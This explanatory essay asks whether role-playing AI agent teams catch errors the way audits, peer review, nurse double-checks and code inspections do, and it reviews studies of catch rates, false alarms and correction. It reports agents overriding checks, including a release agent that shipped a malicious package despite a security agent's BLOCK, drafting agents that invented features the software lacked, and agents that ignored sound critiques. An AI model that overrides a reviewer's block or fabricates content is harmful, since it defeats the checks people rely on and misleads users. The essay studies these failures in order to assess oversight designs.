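# Can role-playing AI agent teams catch errors the way human institutional checks do?

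## What makes a human check catch errors, and what is a role-playing agent team?

An institutional check is an arrangement in which someone examines another person's work and can report, correct or block it. For example, after an employee drafts a company's annual financial report, a second employee reviews the draft, and an outside audit firm tests the figures against invoices and bank records before signing an opinion on them. Peer review at scientific journals and code review in software firms are also institutional checks.

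Developers now build similar arrangements out of language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model connected to documents and tools, so that it can act as well as answer, is called an agent. A developer can give three agents the same company's ledgers and tell one that it is a financial writer, another that it is a reviewer and the third that it is an external auditor. Together they will produce an annual report with review notes and an audit opinion. A role-playing agent team is a group like this, in which several agents with different job descriptions work on one task. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) argue that financial reports need independent audits because accountants should not certify their own work, and that, for the same reason, an agent should not approve code it wrote.

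The two processes can produce similar paperwork, but that doesn't show that the agents' review catches errors the way the human review does. Whether it does depends on what the human review was doing to catch them.

### Noticing, reporting, correcting

For a check to remove an error, the checker has to notice and report it, and somebody has to correct it. American audit rules explicitly separate these steps. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed US companies. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, auditors accumulate the misstatements they find, except clearly trivial ones. They report these to management early enough for management to correct the accounts, which the auditors do not edit themselves. They then examine whether management recorded the corrections properly and what remains uncorrected.

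An error gets fixed only if the reviewer notices it, the reviewer reports it, and the author corrects it, so the success rates of these steps multiply. Suppose a reviewer notices 80% of the errors in a report and tells the author about 90% of those, and the author fixes 75% of the errors he hears about. Then 54% of the errors get fixed (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75). A reviewer who noticed every error would raise that only to about 68%, because some errors would still go unreported or uncorrected.

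Each step can fail while the others work. Failures to notice are hard to observe from outside because a missed error leaves no trace in the reviewer's notes. *Audit Engagement Review*, an accounting study, measures them indirectly by looking for visible mistakes in published audit reports that a working review should have caught. When a report had such mistakes, the accounts it covered were more likely to have misstatements that were discovered later.

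In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents worked for different people or companies. They found no case of an agent going back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. That finding concerns checks that agents start on their own, and an agent told to verify claims might well do better.

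Reporting fails when the second employee sees that a January sale was counted in December's revenue but keeps quiet because the author is her manager. Accounting researchers commonly define audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe a loosely similar failure in AI agents, which they call "detection without consequence". In their runs, a shopping agent read a merchant's message that an item would be back in 18 days, noted that the warehouse manifest showed units available, and gave up on the purchase anyway.

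Checkers have less control over correction than over any other step. In *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper studied adjustments that auditors had proposed and management could record or waive. Waived adjustments were associated with material misstatements and with incentives to hit earnings targets. Under AS 2810, auditors must also watch for managers who make the corrections that raise reported earnings but not those that lower them. US federal agencies also leave some audit recommendations unimplemented. By January 2026, according to Legis1, they had implemented 77% of those that the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, had issued five years earlier. The rest were still open, though some may have lapsed for good reasons.

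The plainest agent example comes from a software-release task run by Shekkizhar and colleagues. An agent in the security role noticed a malicious package and reported it with the word BLOCK, but the agent in the release engineer's role shipped the code.

Broader evidence suggests that agent teams are weak at correcting mistakes. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 agent discussions that ended in a wrong answer and found failures to recover from a mistake in 94.9% of them. That figure partly reflects how the sample was chosen, since a discussion that ends wrong after several rounds has almost by definition failed to recover. Their comparison with 500 discussions that ended in a right answer is more informative. Reasoning errors appeared in about 35% of both sets of discussions, so the teams that got the right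 answer had not started out with better reasoning.

### Four mechanisms

Human checkers have reasons to take these steps. The usual explanations of why review works rely mainly on four of these reasons, and each applies to different steps.

Independent incentives mean that the checker gains or loses by something other than the author's success. They serve reporting above all: a reviewer whose bonus does not depend on the report going out on Friday loses little by holding it up. (Audit firms are an awkward case, because the company under audit pays their fee.)

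Liability means that a court or regulator can make a checker pay for an error she missed or concealed. It is supposed to improve both noticing and reporting by penalizing careless reading, and penalizing silence more heavily.

Differing expertise means that the checker knows things the author does not, which helps the checker notice errors. A tax specialist will notice a problem in a depreciation schedule that a generalist would miss, but her knowledge gives her no particular reason to speak up.

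Social accountability means that people expect to have to explain their judgements to others whose opinion matters to them. It is meant to help reviewers notice errors by making them read more carefully, and to encourage authors to correct known errors by making it embarrassing not to. It could make reviewers more or less likely to report errors, since the person they answer to may be the one who made the mistake.

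### How an agent team is built

Every agent runs on a base model, the trained model that generates its text. The developer adds a persona, which is a role, character or expertise given to the agent only by text in its prompt ("you are a meticulous external auditor"). The agent's context is everything it can see when it answers, including instructions, documents and earlier messages. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares a team of such agents to a network of computers. Each agent works from its own context and sees only part of the task, agents coordinate by passing messages, and any of them may be wrong.

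In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) built the Perseverance Composition Engine, a document-writing system explicitly modelled on institutions. An agent called the Composer drafts a text from source documents. A second agent, the Corroborator, can read the sources and judges the draft either substantiated or fabricated. A fabricated draft goes back to the Composer with a list of the unsupported claims. A substantiated draft goes to the Critic, which cannot see the sources and scores the draft from 0 to 100 for argument and clarity. The draft is finished if it scores at least 85. Otherwise it returns to the Composer with all the feedback so far. Projects took 4.3 rounds on average.

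The Critic cannot see the sources because the software never gives it the function that retrieves them, not because it is instructed not to look. Waites points out that human institutions have to rely on rules and trust for this, since a referee in a blind peer review can always look up who wrote the paper. An agent team can therefore be stricter about withholding information than the institution it copies.

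Agents may send each other ordinary prose or structured messages that are more like forms. The system built by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, which handles financial data with more than 50 specialised agents, uses structured messages and filters them by role. For example, if a piece of code needs three attempts, the managing agents receive only the version that passed.

A team also needs a way to decide when the work is finished. This may be the most important design choice for catching errors, because it determines whether the team must act on a reported error. Waites's system uses a score threshold. In the system of Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, critics judge the work against criteria fixed before it began and can veto it; if the team keeps failing, the system refers the matter to the human user. Both designs implement separation of duties, the rule that no single person or agent both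 performs a task and approves it. The release engineer who shipped the malicious package worked under no such rule, and the recipient of the security agent's BLOCK message could ignore it.

Two agents on a team can differ in their prompts, contexts, tools, base models and training. Prompts nearly always differ, since that is what makes it a role-playing team, and a prompt takes only a few minutes to write. Contexts and tools also differ in more careful designs, as with the Corroborator and the Critic. The agents often share a base model. Waites used a single model family, Anthropic's Claude 4.5, and Mieczkowski and colleagues built each of their experimental coding teams from one base model.

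Some teams are exceptions and use cross-model review, in which the reviewer's base model differs from the writer's. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues run writers and critics on models from different vendors. In Microsoft's research assistant, Researcher, OpenAI's GPT writes a report and Anthropic's Claude then reviews it, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. Training a model for its specific job is even less common. Teams usually take a general-purpose model and tell it what job it has.

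In the simplest teams, the "auditor" is the same model that wrote the work, reading the same documents under another job title. Pitre and colleagues suspect that agents running on one model share blind spots, which seems plausible. Of the four mechanisms, differing expertise is the most obvious one for a developer to build in, by giving agents different documents, tools or models. Developers have no obvious way to build in incentives, liability or accountability, so any counterpart to these would have to come from the model's training or from how it responds to being told that it has something at stake.

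### Measuring how well a check works

Take 100 documents, of which 20 contain an error. A reviewer flags 30 documents, and 15 of those flags are right.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of real errors that the reviewer reports: 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that she reports as faulty: 15 of 80, or about 19%. Precision is the share of her reports that are correct: 15 of 30, or 50%. F1 combines precision and catch rate in one score from 0 to 1:

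F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6

A catch rate alone is a poor measure of a reviewer, because anyone can get a perfect one by flagging everything. A reviewer who flags all 100 documents catches all 20 errors, but her false-alarm rate is 100% and the author still doesn't know which documents contain errors. A reviewer who tosses a coin over each document will flag about half the documents with errors and about half the sound ones. The gap between a reviewer's catch rate and her false-alarm rate, here 75% against 19%, shows how much better she does than the coin. False alarms also do damage, particularly in an agent team that acts on every flag automatically, since the author may change something that was right.

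A weakness of F1 is that it depends on how common errors are. Suppose the same reviewer, with the same 75% catch rate and 19% false-alarm rate, reads 1,000 documents of which only 20 are faulty. She still catches 15, but now raises about 184 false alarms, so her precision drops below 8% and her F1 to about 0.14. This matters for experiments with planted errors, which researchers insert to count how many a reviewer catches. If they plant errors in half the documents, precision and F1 will be far higher than in an office where one document in fifty is wrong.

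All of these measures require knowing which documents are faulty. The Corroborator in Waites's system judged 381 of 733 documents, or 52%, to be fabricated. Waites reads the near-even split as a sign of genuine quality control, but random guessing would also have produced one. Individual rejections that Waites describes look sound; in one, the Corroborator objected that a draft claimed "comprehensive provenance tracking" when the documentation described no such chain of records. But without an independent count of the fabrications, we can't calculate a catch rate or a false-alarm rate from the 52%. Human checks need the same scrutiny, since their measured catch rates are often well short of perfect.

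A catch rate measures only the share of errors that a reviewer notices and reports. If the reviewer of the 100 documents flags 15 of the 20 errors, or 75%, but the author ignores a third of those flags, 10 errors still remain in the final versions.

Comparing a team with a single agent is also difficult because teams usually do more work. A project in Waites's system involves three agents and an average of 4.3 rounds, so it can take a dozen calls to a model. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report an overhead of 38.6% for their own system. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that resource demands grow quickly as agents exchange messages, while adding agents does not guarantee gains.

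If a team of three beats one agent that answered once, the extra reading and rewriting may explain the whole difference. A fair test therefore uses matched compute, meaning the single agent gets as many calls as the team, or as many tokens (the chunks of text vendors use to measure and charge for use). The agent can use them to reread its draft, or to write several drafts and choose between them.

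*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) compares two versions of Microsoft's Researcher on 100 research tasks, one with a reviewing model and one with a single model. The reviewed reports scored 2.58 points higher on factual accuracy and 3.33 points higher on breadth and depth. The post gives no token counts for either version. The result is useful to a customer deciding whether to switch the reviewer on, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from having a separate reviewer or from giving the report a second pass of any kind. The natural comparison would have been with a version in which GPT made a second pass over its own draft.

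## How often do human checks catch errors?

When researchers plant errors in scientific papers, expert reviewers typically report between a quarter and a third of them. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues argue that AI tools for peer review should be compared with this record rather than with an idealised reviewer. Agent teams that imitate other human checks should also be compared with how well those checks perform in practice, though performance varies between kinds of check and there is little evidence for some of them.

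### Planted errors in peer review

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer during the study. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

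The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments that can make one treatment look better than it is. Although this is one of the best reasons to reject a paper, fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection mentioned it, compared with more than 60% of those who recommended rejection.

Two earlier experiments gave similar results. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses, and according to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 16% found none. Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, sent a fictitious manuscript with ten major errors to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal. The reviewers found about a third of the major errors,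 and two thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

These counts may understate what reviewers noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care who unknowingly reviewed a doctored BMJ paper, described her review in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had told the editors that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered more detail, which they never requested. Her review gave the editors enough to reject the paper, but it would score only three in an error count.

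Greenhalgh's objection is a good one, but it probably doesn't explain most of the misses. If reviewers commonly stopped listing errors once they had seen enough to reject a paper, those who recommended rejection should have reported relatively few. Schroter and colleagues found that they reported more errors than the other reviewers, who had less reason to stop early because they were supposedly telling the authors what to fix.

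More seriously, neither Schroter's team nor Godlee's measured false alarms, so their results provide only half of what we need for a fair comparison with agents.

Planted errors might also be unusually hard or easy to find, but reviewers do not appear to do better with naturally occurring problems. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of randomised trials in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies.

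Training helps reviewers a little. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, estimates that training helps them find 0.55 more errors per paper (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). It rates the certainty of this estimate as low because it comes from a single trial of 418 reviewers. In the BMJ's training trial, the benefit was no longer apparent after six months, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a peer-review reform group. Longer education may help somewhat more. Van Rooyen and colleagues analysed 286 pairs of reviews and reported at the 1997 Peer Review Congress that reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but only by a quarter of a standard deviation.

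Godlee and colleagues also varied the conditions of review, hiding the authors' names from some reviewers and asking some to sign their reports. The average number of weaknesses found stayed between 1.7 and 2.1 out of eight. One group didn't know it was in a study, and its performance did not differ significantly from the others'.

### Double-checking medication

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it to a patient. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose for herself. In a primed check, the first nurse says something that may influence the second nurse's answer, such as "that's five milligrams, isn't it?" while holding up a syringe.

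Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. The nurses complied almost every time, but only 36 of these doses (1%) received an independent check. Another 92.5% received a primed check, and the remaining 6.5% received an incomplete check or none.

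Where policy required a double-check, doses that received one did not have a significantly lower error rate than doses that did not. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), but the data are compatible with either a useful reduction in errors or a small increase. The data include only 36 independent checks, so they provide almost no evidence about that kind of check.

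The results were better where double-checking was optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of 1,577 such doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416. Perhaps nurses check more attentively when they have asked for the check because something worries them. Nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful to begin with, and it is hard to separate these explanations in an observational study.

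Earlier research doesn't settle whether double-checking reduces medication errors. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and judged three to be of good quality. Of those three, one showed significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one showed no association, and one reported only how often nurses complied. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

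The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organisation, responded to this review by arguing that hospitals should keep using independent double-checks judiciously. That is reasonable, because a poor result for primed checks doesn't show that independent checks also perform poorly. Some experimental evidence also supports using a second checker. Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned nurses to check medication alone or in pairs in a simulation with intentional errors, and the pairs identified a higher proportion of the errors.

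Double-checks in Westbrook and colleagues' study took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without. If both studies' figures applied in one hospital, its nurses would spend about 124 hours on double-checks for every error they prevented. That could be worthwhile for chemotherapy but not for paracetamol.

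Health workers can do much better than journal reviewers when the hazards are concrete. In the *Opioid Room of Horrors* simulation, participants identified or avoided a median of six of the eight planted medication hazards. But they completed a median of only one of the seven double-check steps, and only 55% noticed a documented allergy.

### Inspecting and reviewing code

The best-known high catch rate for a human check comes from software. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a procedure that Fagan had developed at IBM. A trained moderator led a small team, including the program's designer, its coder and a tester, through the work in a meeting. The team used checklists and recorded each defect, and the work could not move on until someone had verified the corrections. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and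 colleagues, 2026) states that Fagan reported that inspections found most errors before testing began, and up to 80% in some cases.

Fagan's catch rate isn't directly comparable with the 30% for peer review. Fagan counted errors in real projects, so the total left out any that nobody ever found, which makes the catch rate look higher than it was. The 80% was also the top of the range. Even so, inspection teams had advantages that journal reviewers lack, including a checklist, paid time and the author in the room.

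Later research suggests that the inspection meeting contributed less than Fagan thought. Kamalı and colleagues describe a study by Votta in which people found most defects while preparing alone, and one by Johnson and Tjahjono that found no significant difference between inspections with and without a meeting.

How each person reads appears to matter more. A column in *Communications of the ACM* describes an experiment by Porter and Votta in which each participant looked for particular classes of error. These inspections found more errors than Fagan's method. One likely reason is that people with different assignments spend less time finding the same errors.

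Few firms kept up formal inspections. The programmer Kent Beck writes in *Party of One for Code Review!* that "hardly anyone actually did it" because it was too tedious. Most firms now use a lighter process in which a colleague reads a proposed change online and comments before approving it. Beck admits he has approved changes he didn't have time to understand.

Lighter reviews produce many comments that have little to do with whether the program works. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, found that about three quarters of the defects reviewers identified affected how easy the code was to understand and change, not what the program did. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that Microsoft developers named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but only about one comment in seven was about a defect. Neither result is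 a catch rate, because nobody knows how many defects the code contained. Comments about readability may prevent future errors by making the code easier to work on.

### Why a second checker may add little

If reviewers each find 30% of the errors in a paper, three of them working independently would together find 66% (1 − 0.7³) if every error were equally easy to find. In practice, some errors are much easier to find than others. Suppose a paper has nine errors, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of three conspicuous ones and a 15% chance of finding each of the other six. Each reviewer still finds 30% on average, but three reviewers together find only 57%, because they often find the same conspicuous errors.

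That calculation assumes that each reviewer works as hard as she would have alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), arguing that adding guards to a nuclear facility could make it less secure. A single cause can defeat several safeguards at once, and each additional guard is another person who might help a thief. Guards may also shirk because they expect others to do the work, and managers who believe they are well protected may take more risks. Sagan relied on theory and case histories, which show how redundancy can backfire but not how often it does.

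Psychologists have measured shirking in groups, which they call social loafing. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, asked students wearing blindfolds and headphones to shout as loudly as they could. When students believed that five others were shouting with them, they made about 74% as much noise as when they believed they were alone. They were shouting alone both times, so poor coordination can't explain the difference. Shouting is very different from checking a dose, so the effect may not be the same size there.

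A loss of effort on this scale could cancel much of the benefit of a second check. Suppose a nurse checking alone catches 70% of errors. A second, equally careful nurse checking independently would bring the total to 91%. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 50%, the pair catches 75%. If each drops to 45%, the pair catches slightly fewer errors than the first nurse did alone.

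Hospitals show signs of this. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, cite evidence that nurses may treat the check as routine, leave responsibility to each other, or hesitate to question a more senior colleague's preparation. They also found practical obstacles, such as interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse available. Loafing could therefore partly explain why the checks Westbrook's team observed did so little, but priming might be enough to explain it, since nearly all of those checks were primed.

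### Deterrence and later correction

Reviewers often miss most of the planted errors, so part of the value of human checks may come from something other than detection, such as deterrence. People may work more carefully or honestly because they know someone might examine the result. Planted-error experiments can't measure this effect, because the researchers insert the errors after the author has finished.

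A check doesn't need a high catch rate to deter people. If a contractor could gain $1,000 by overbilling and an auditor would catch him 30% of the time, any fine above about $3,333 would make him lose money on average by overbilling. Deterrence only affects choices, such as whether to cheat or how carefully to proofread. Fear of reviewers won't make a scientist fix her biased randomisation if she doesn't know it's biased.

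There is good evidence that checks deter dishonesty. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Officials in some villages were told in advance that government auditors would definitely examine their project, when the usual chance of an audit was 4%. In those villages, the share of spending that could not be accounted for fell by about eight percentage points. In an experiment in Gujarat, factories also polluted less once pollution auditors had reason to report truthfully.

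The case is much weaker for honest mistakes in science. Some authors probably reread their methods section because they expect a hostile reviewer, but that is mostly a guess. In a synthesis of randomised experiments on peer review, revised in January 2026, the economist Kevin Boudreau notes that there has been little causal research on the subject.

Human institutions can also correct errors that a check has missed. *Fooled by a fake peer review* (Braun, 2016) describes how the *British Journal of Clinical Pharmacology* retracted an article with grave errors after an agency had supplied fake reviews of it. The journal's editor-in-chief wrote publicly about the episode, which gave other editors a chance to look for the same trick.

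But we can't tell from examples of retraction what share of published errors get corrected, and journals sometimes decline to correct them. In 2015 COMPare, a project that checked published clinical trials for misreported outcomes, sent the *New England Journal of Medicine* a letter about one such trial. The journal declined to print it, citing limited space, and added that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, the standard guidelines for reporting trials.

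## Does a separate reviewing agent catch more errors than a model working alone?

In controlled comparisons, a separate reviewing agent sometimes helps, but a single model that checks the work several times can do as well or better. Dividing a review among agents tends to catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. These results are less encouraging than the reports of agent-team developers, who often say their reviewing agents catch a large share of errors.

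### Reports from working systems

Waites tried the Perseverance Composition Engine on 474 small writing and curation tasks and reports that it completed 69% of them, at an average cost of $0.29 per completed project. Quality scores rose by an average of 79% between the first draft and the accepted one.

In one project, the system was documenting its own features. The Corroborator, the agent that checks drafts against the sources, rejected six drafts in a row because they described plausible features that the software did not have. In another, Waites assigned a literature review that the system could not write from its sources without inventing material. It tried to invent some at first, but over five rounds of feedback it moved towards declining the task and proposing alternatives, although nobody had instructed it to refuse.

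Waites acknowledges that these observations do not come from a controlled experiment. No single Claude model was given the same sources and five attempts, so we can't tell whether one working alone would also have refused the impossible task. The quality scores came from the system's own Critic. A project cannot finish until the Critic gives it at least 85 out of 100, so every accepted draft that began below 85 must show a higher score, whether or not a human reader would see an improvement. Every agent ran on Claude 4.5, so the Corroborator may have missed some of the same unsupported claims that the Composer missed. The system also drafted the paper that reports these results, under Waites's direction.

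In the "team of rivals" system, separate critics examine the plan, the code and the output. The design follows the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every layer of defence has holes, but few errors get through if the holes are in different places. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, who work for Isotopes AI, the company behind the system, report that over 522 sessions of live use it intercepted more than 90% of errors before users saw them.

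The 90% has the same weakness as Fagan's 80% for code inspections, since the total leaves out any errors that nobody found. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues cite an experiment that avoids this problem by planting errors. Huang and colleagues corrupted some agents' messages and found that adding agents to challenge or inspect the others' work recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. That figure is a best case, and planted errors may be easier to catch than ordinary mistakes, because there is no particular reason for a reviewer with the same base model as the author to share an error that a researcher inserted.

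*AutoMETA* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) compares a team of agents with a single model on meta-analysis, which combines the results of similar studies into one estimate. Each agent in the team reads one study, extracts its numbers with page references, criticises the other agents' extractions and revises its own. Ordinary statistical software then pools the numbers. Lee and Ryu used the system to redo eight published cardiology meta-analyses, covering 114 studies. The team's estimates differed from the published ones by a median of 6.4%, compared with 34.0% for the single model.

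The difference is large, but the single model had to process all the studies in sequence, had no chance to revise, and left uncertain entries blank. Lee and Ryu also tested reduced versions of AutoMETA, such as one without the critique and revision rounds and one without the rules that enforce the protocol. The error rose to between 12.4% and 28.1%. Critique probably helps, but the version without it also had no revision round. A better control would have each agent revise its own extraction without reading anyone else's comments. Eight meta-analyses is also a very small sample, especially since a few outliers heavily skewed the errors.

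### A second agent or a second look?

In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), neither self-review nor a single round of separate review improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on 105 programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. Claude played every role. It solved 77% of the problems when working alone, when it criticised and revised its own program, and when a separate agent wrote the critique. With two separate reviewers it solved 75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

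More elaborate teams did better. In a design called MARS, three reviewers report to a fourth agent, which decides whether the author must revise. That team solved 82% of the problems. Qiu and Gill's own design solved 87% with a reviewer and a critic that challenges the review before the author sees it. They emphasise that their design uses three agents, compared with five for MARS. But the reviewer and critic can exchange up to five rounds of messages, and the process starts again after every edit, so the number of agents is a poor measure of the amount of computation. A single model with the same number of calls might have closed some of the gap of about ten problems.

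Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested different reviewers on one model's solutions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three models then each reviewed these solutions without seeing the correct answers: Gemini itself; gpt-oss-20b, a mid-tier model from a different family; and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini revised it once using the critique.

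| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| Gemini (self-review) | 41 of 48 (85%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 (56%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 (4%) | 0 of 52 (0%) | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Gemini had by far the highest catch rate, but chance could explain its six-point gain (p = 0.146). gpt-oss-20b caught fewer errors but raised the score by 12 points, which chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.0005). Llama roughly doubled the number of tokens without changing any answers.

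Gemini and gpt-oss-20b were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by the gap between catch rate and false-alarm rate (50 and 54 percentage points, respectively). But gpt-oss-20b was much more selective. Of the 28 answers it rejected, 27 were wrong, compared with 41 of the 59 that Gemini rejected.

These results only tentatively favour a separate reviewer. The difference between final scores of 58 and 64 is not statistically significant (p = 0.238). gpt-oss-20b also differs from Gemini in ability and training, so the experiment can't show which of these made it a better reviewer.

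Gemini rejected 35% of its own correct answers, which is surprising because earlier research suggested that models favour their own output. Tanveer cites Zheng and colleagues (2023), who documented this self-preference in models acting as judges, and describes the new result as the opposite effect.

The two findings may be compatible, because a judge that prefers its own answer to a rival's is comparing two answers, whereas Gemini was deciding whether one answer was right. Tanveer also didn't ask Gemini to review other models' solutions. If Gemini would have rejected half of their correct answers, it is a harsh reviewer that still favours its own work. To measure self-preference in reviewing, researchers would need to give the same reviewer correct and incorrect answers from several models and compare its false-alarm and catch rates for each model.

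### Dividing a review among several agents

Some developers split a review so that each agent checks part of it. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, tested this with 300 synthetic credit memos, which assess applicants for credit. Each memo had to meet six requirements, such as stating the same monthly income throughout and getting its sums right. A single agent checked all six in one call. Three agents on the same model checked two each, with identical wording and no role descriptions. Liu knew which of the 1,800 combinations of memo and requirement contained an error, so could measure both catch and false-alarm rates.

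Some of the errors were fairly subtle. One memo gave the applicant's monthly income as NT$37,000 but tested affordability on NT$31,700. The stated reason was that the lower figure excluded overtime that might not recur, which sounds reasonable but conflicts with the income stated elsewhere.

Liu also ran the single agent three times on each memo to match the team's number of calls. Under a majority rule, an error counted as reported if at least two runs flagged it, and under an any-flag rule, one was enough. The table gives the catch rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

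| Model | Single agent | Team of three | Single agent, majority of three runs | Single agent, any of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% / 16.0% | 73.3% / 25.4% | 58.9% / 14.0% | 85.4% / 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2% / 4.7% | 83.4% / 7.6% | 84.0% / 4.8% | 95.6% / 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5% / 1.3% | 87.7% / 2.5% | 84.3% / 0.3% | 92.9% / 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4% / 0.0% | 99.1% / 1.3% | 99.7% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 0.1% |

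The team caught more errors than one call to a single agent on three of the four models, but it raised more false alarms on all four. These effects largely cancelled out, so balanced accuracy (the average of the share of errors caught and the share of sound items passed) changed by no more than two percentage points on any model. Sonnet's single agent already caught almost every error, so dividing the work could catch few more, and it added false alarms.

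When run three times, the single agent had higher balanced accuracy than the team on the two Claude models, by 2.4 points on Haiku and 1.1 on Sonnet under the any-flag rule. Liu had not specified this comparison in advance. It also gave both sides the same number of calls but not the same number of tokens. The three runs used about three times the tokens of a single call, and the team used a little over two times.

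Whether the team is worth using also depends on how common errors are. Liu put errors in 37% of the combinations, far more than a bank would normally see. If the rate were 2%, Haiku's team would beat a single call only if a missed error cost more than about 11 times as much as a false alarm. At that rate, one of the three-run rules did better than the team at every cost ratio Liu tried, from 1 to 200.

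Liu's false-alarm rates probably make the teams look worse than they were. In most of the Haiku team's false alarms, the agent quoted a sentence that did break a requirement, but one assigned to another agent. A person reading the flag would probably have found the error anyway. On the other hand, Liu told agents in the main experiment to decide each requirement once and not return to it. When Liu dropped that instruction for 100 memos, the team's excess of false alarms grew on all four models.

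Other studies have found a similar trade-off, including Liu's study of Dude, a system that looks for discrepancies between scientific papers and their code. Without a final filter, its team of agents raised the catch rate from 58.7% to 75.0% but lowered precision from 91.5% to 74.2%. Adding the filter restored precision.

A team of agents that screens its own error reports can raise fewer false alarms than a single agent. Liu reports that OptArgus, which checks mathematical models for errors, wrongly flagged 15% of sound items, compared with 52% for a single detector. However, agents added to remove false alarms may also remove correct error reports.

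Liu's design also leaves out some of the best reasons to divide work. Each memo was short enough for one agent to read easily, and the agents had identical tools. A team might do better on a document too long for one agent's context window. For ordinary reasoning problems, Liu cites a study by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent did better on average than five team designs given the same limit on thinking tokens.

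### Why a good critique may change nothing

Liu measured only what reviewers noticed and reported, while Tanveer's experiment also included revision. Gemini correctly rejected 41 of its own wrong answers but repaired only nine, replacing 23 with different wrong answers and leaving nine unchanged. When gpt-oss-20b reviewed Gemini's answers, it correctly rejected 27, of which Gemini repaired 12, replaced 12 with other wrong answers and left three unchanged. Self-review fixed 19% of the original errors and gpt-oss-20b's review fixed 25%, even though self-review had caught many more.

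A reviewer can detect that an answer is wrong without being able to tell the author how to fix it. Tanveer cites a study by Nilayam and colleagues in which models that flagged an error then produced a wrong revision 53% to 94% of the time.

Agents also ignore good critiques of their work. Tanveer describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues on 4,181 mathematics problems, in which a dedicated reviewer had higher precision (0.861) than agents discussing the problem openly (0.644). The team with the dedicated reviewer still did worse, because the reviewer's critiques were less likely to change the answer.

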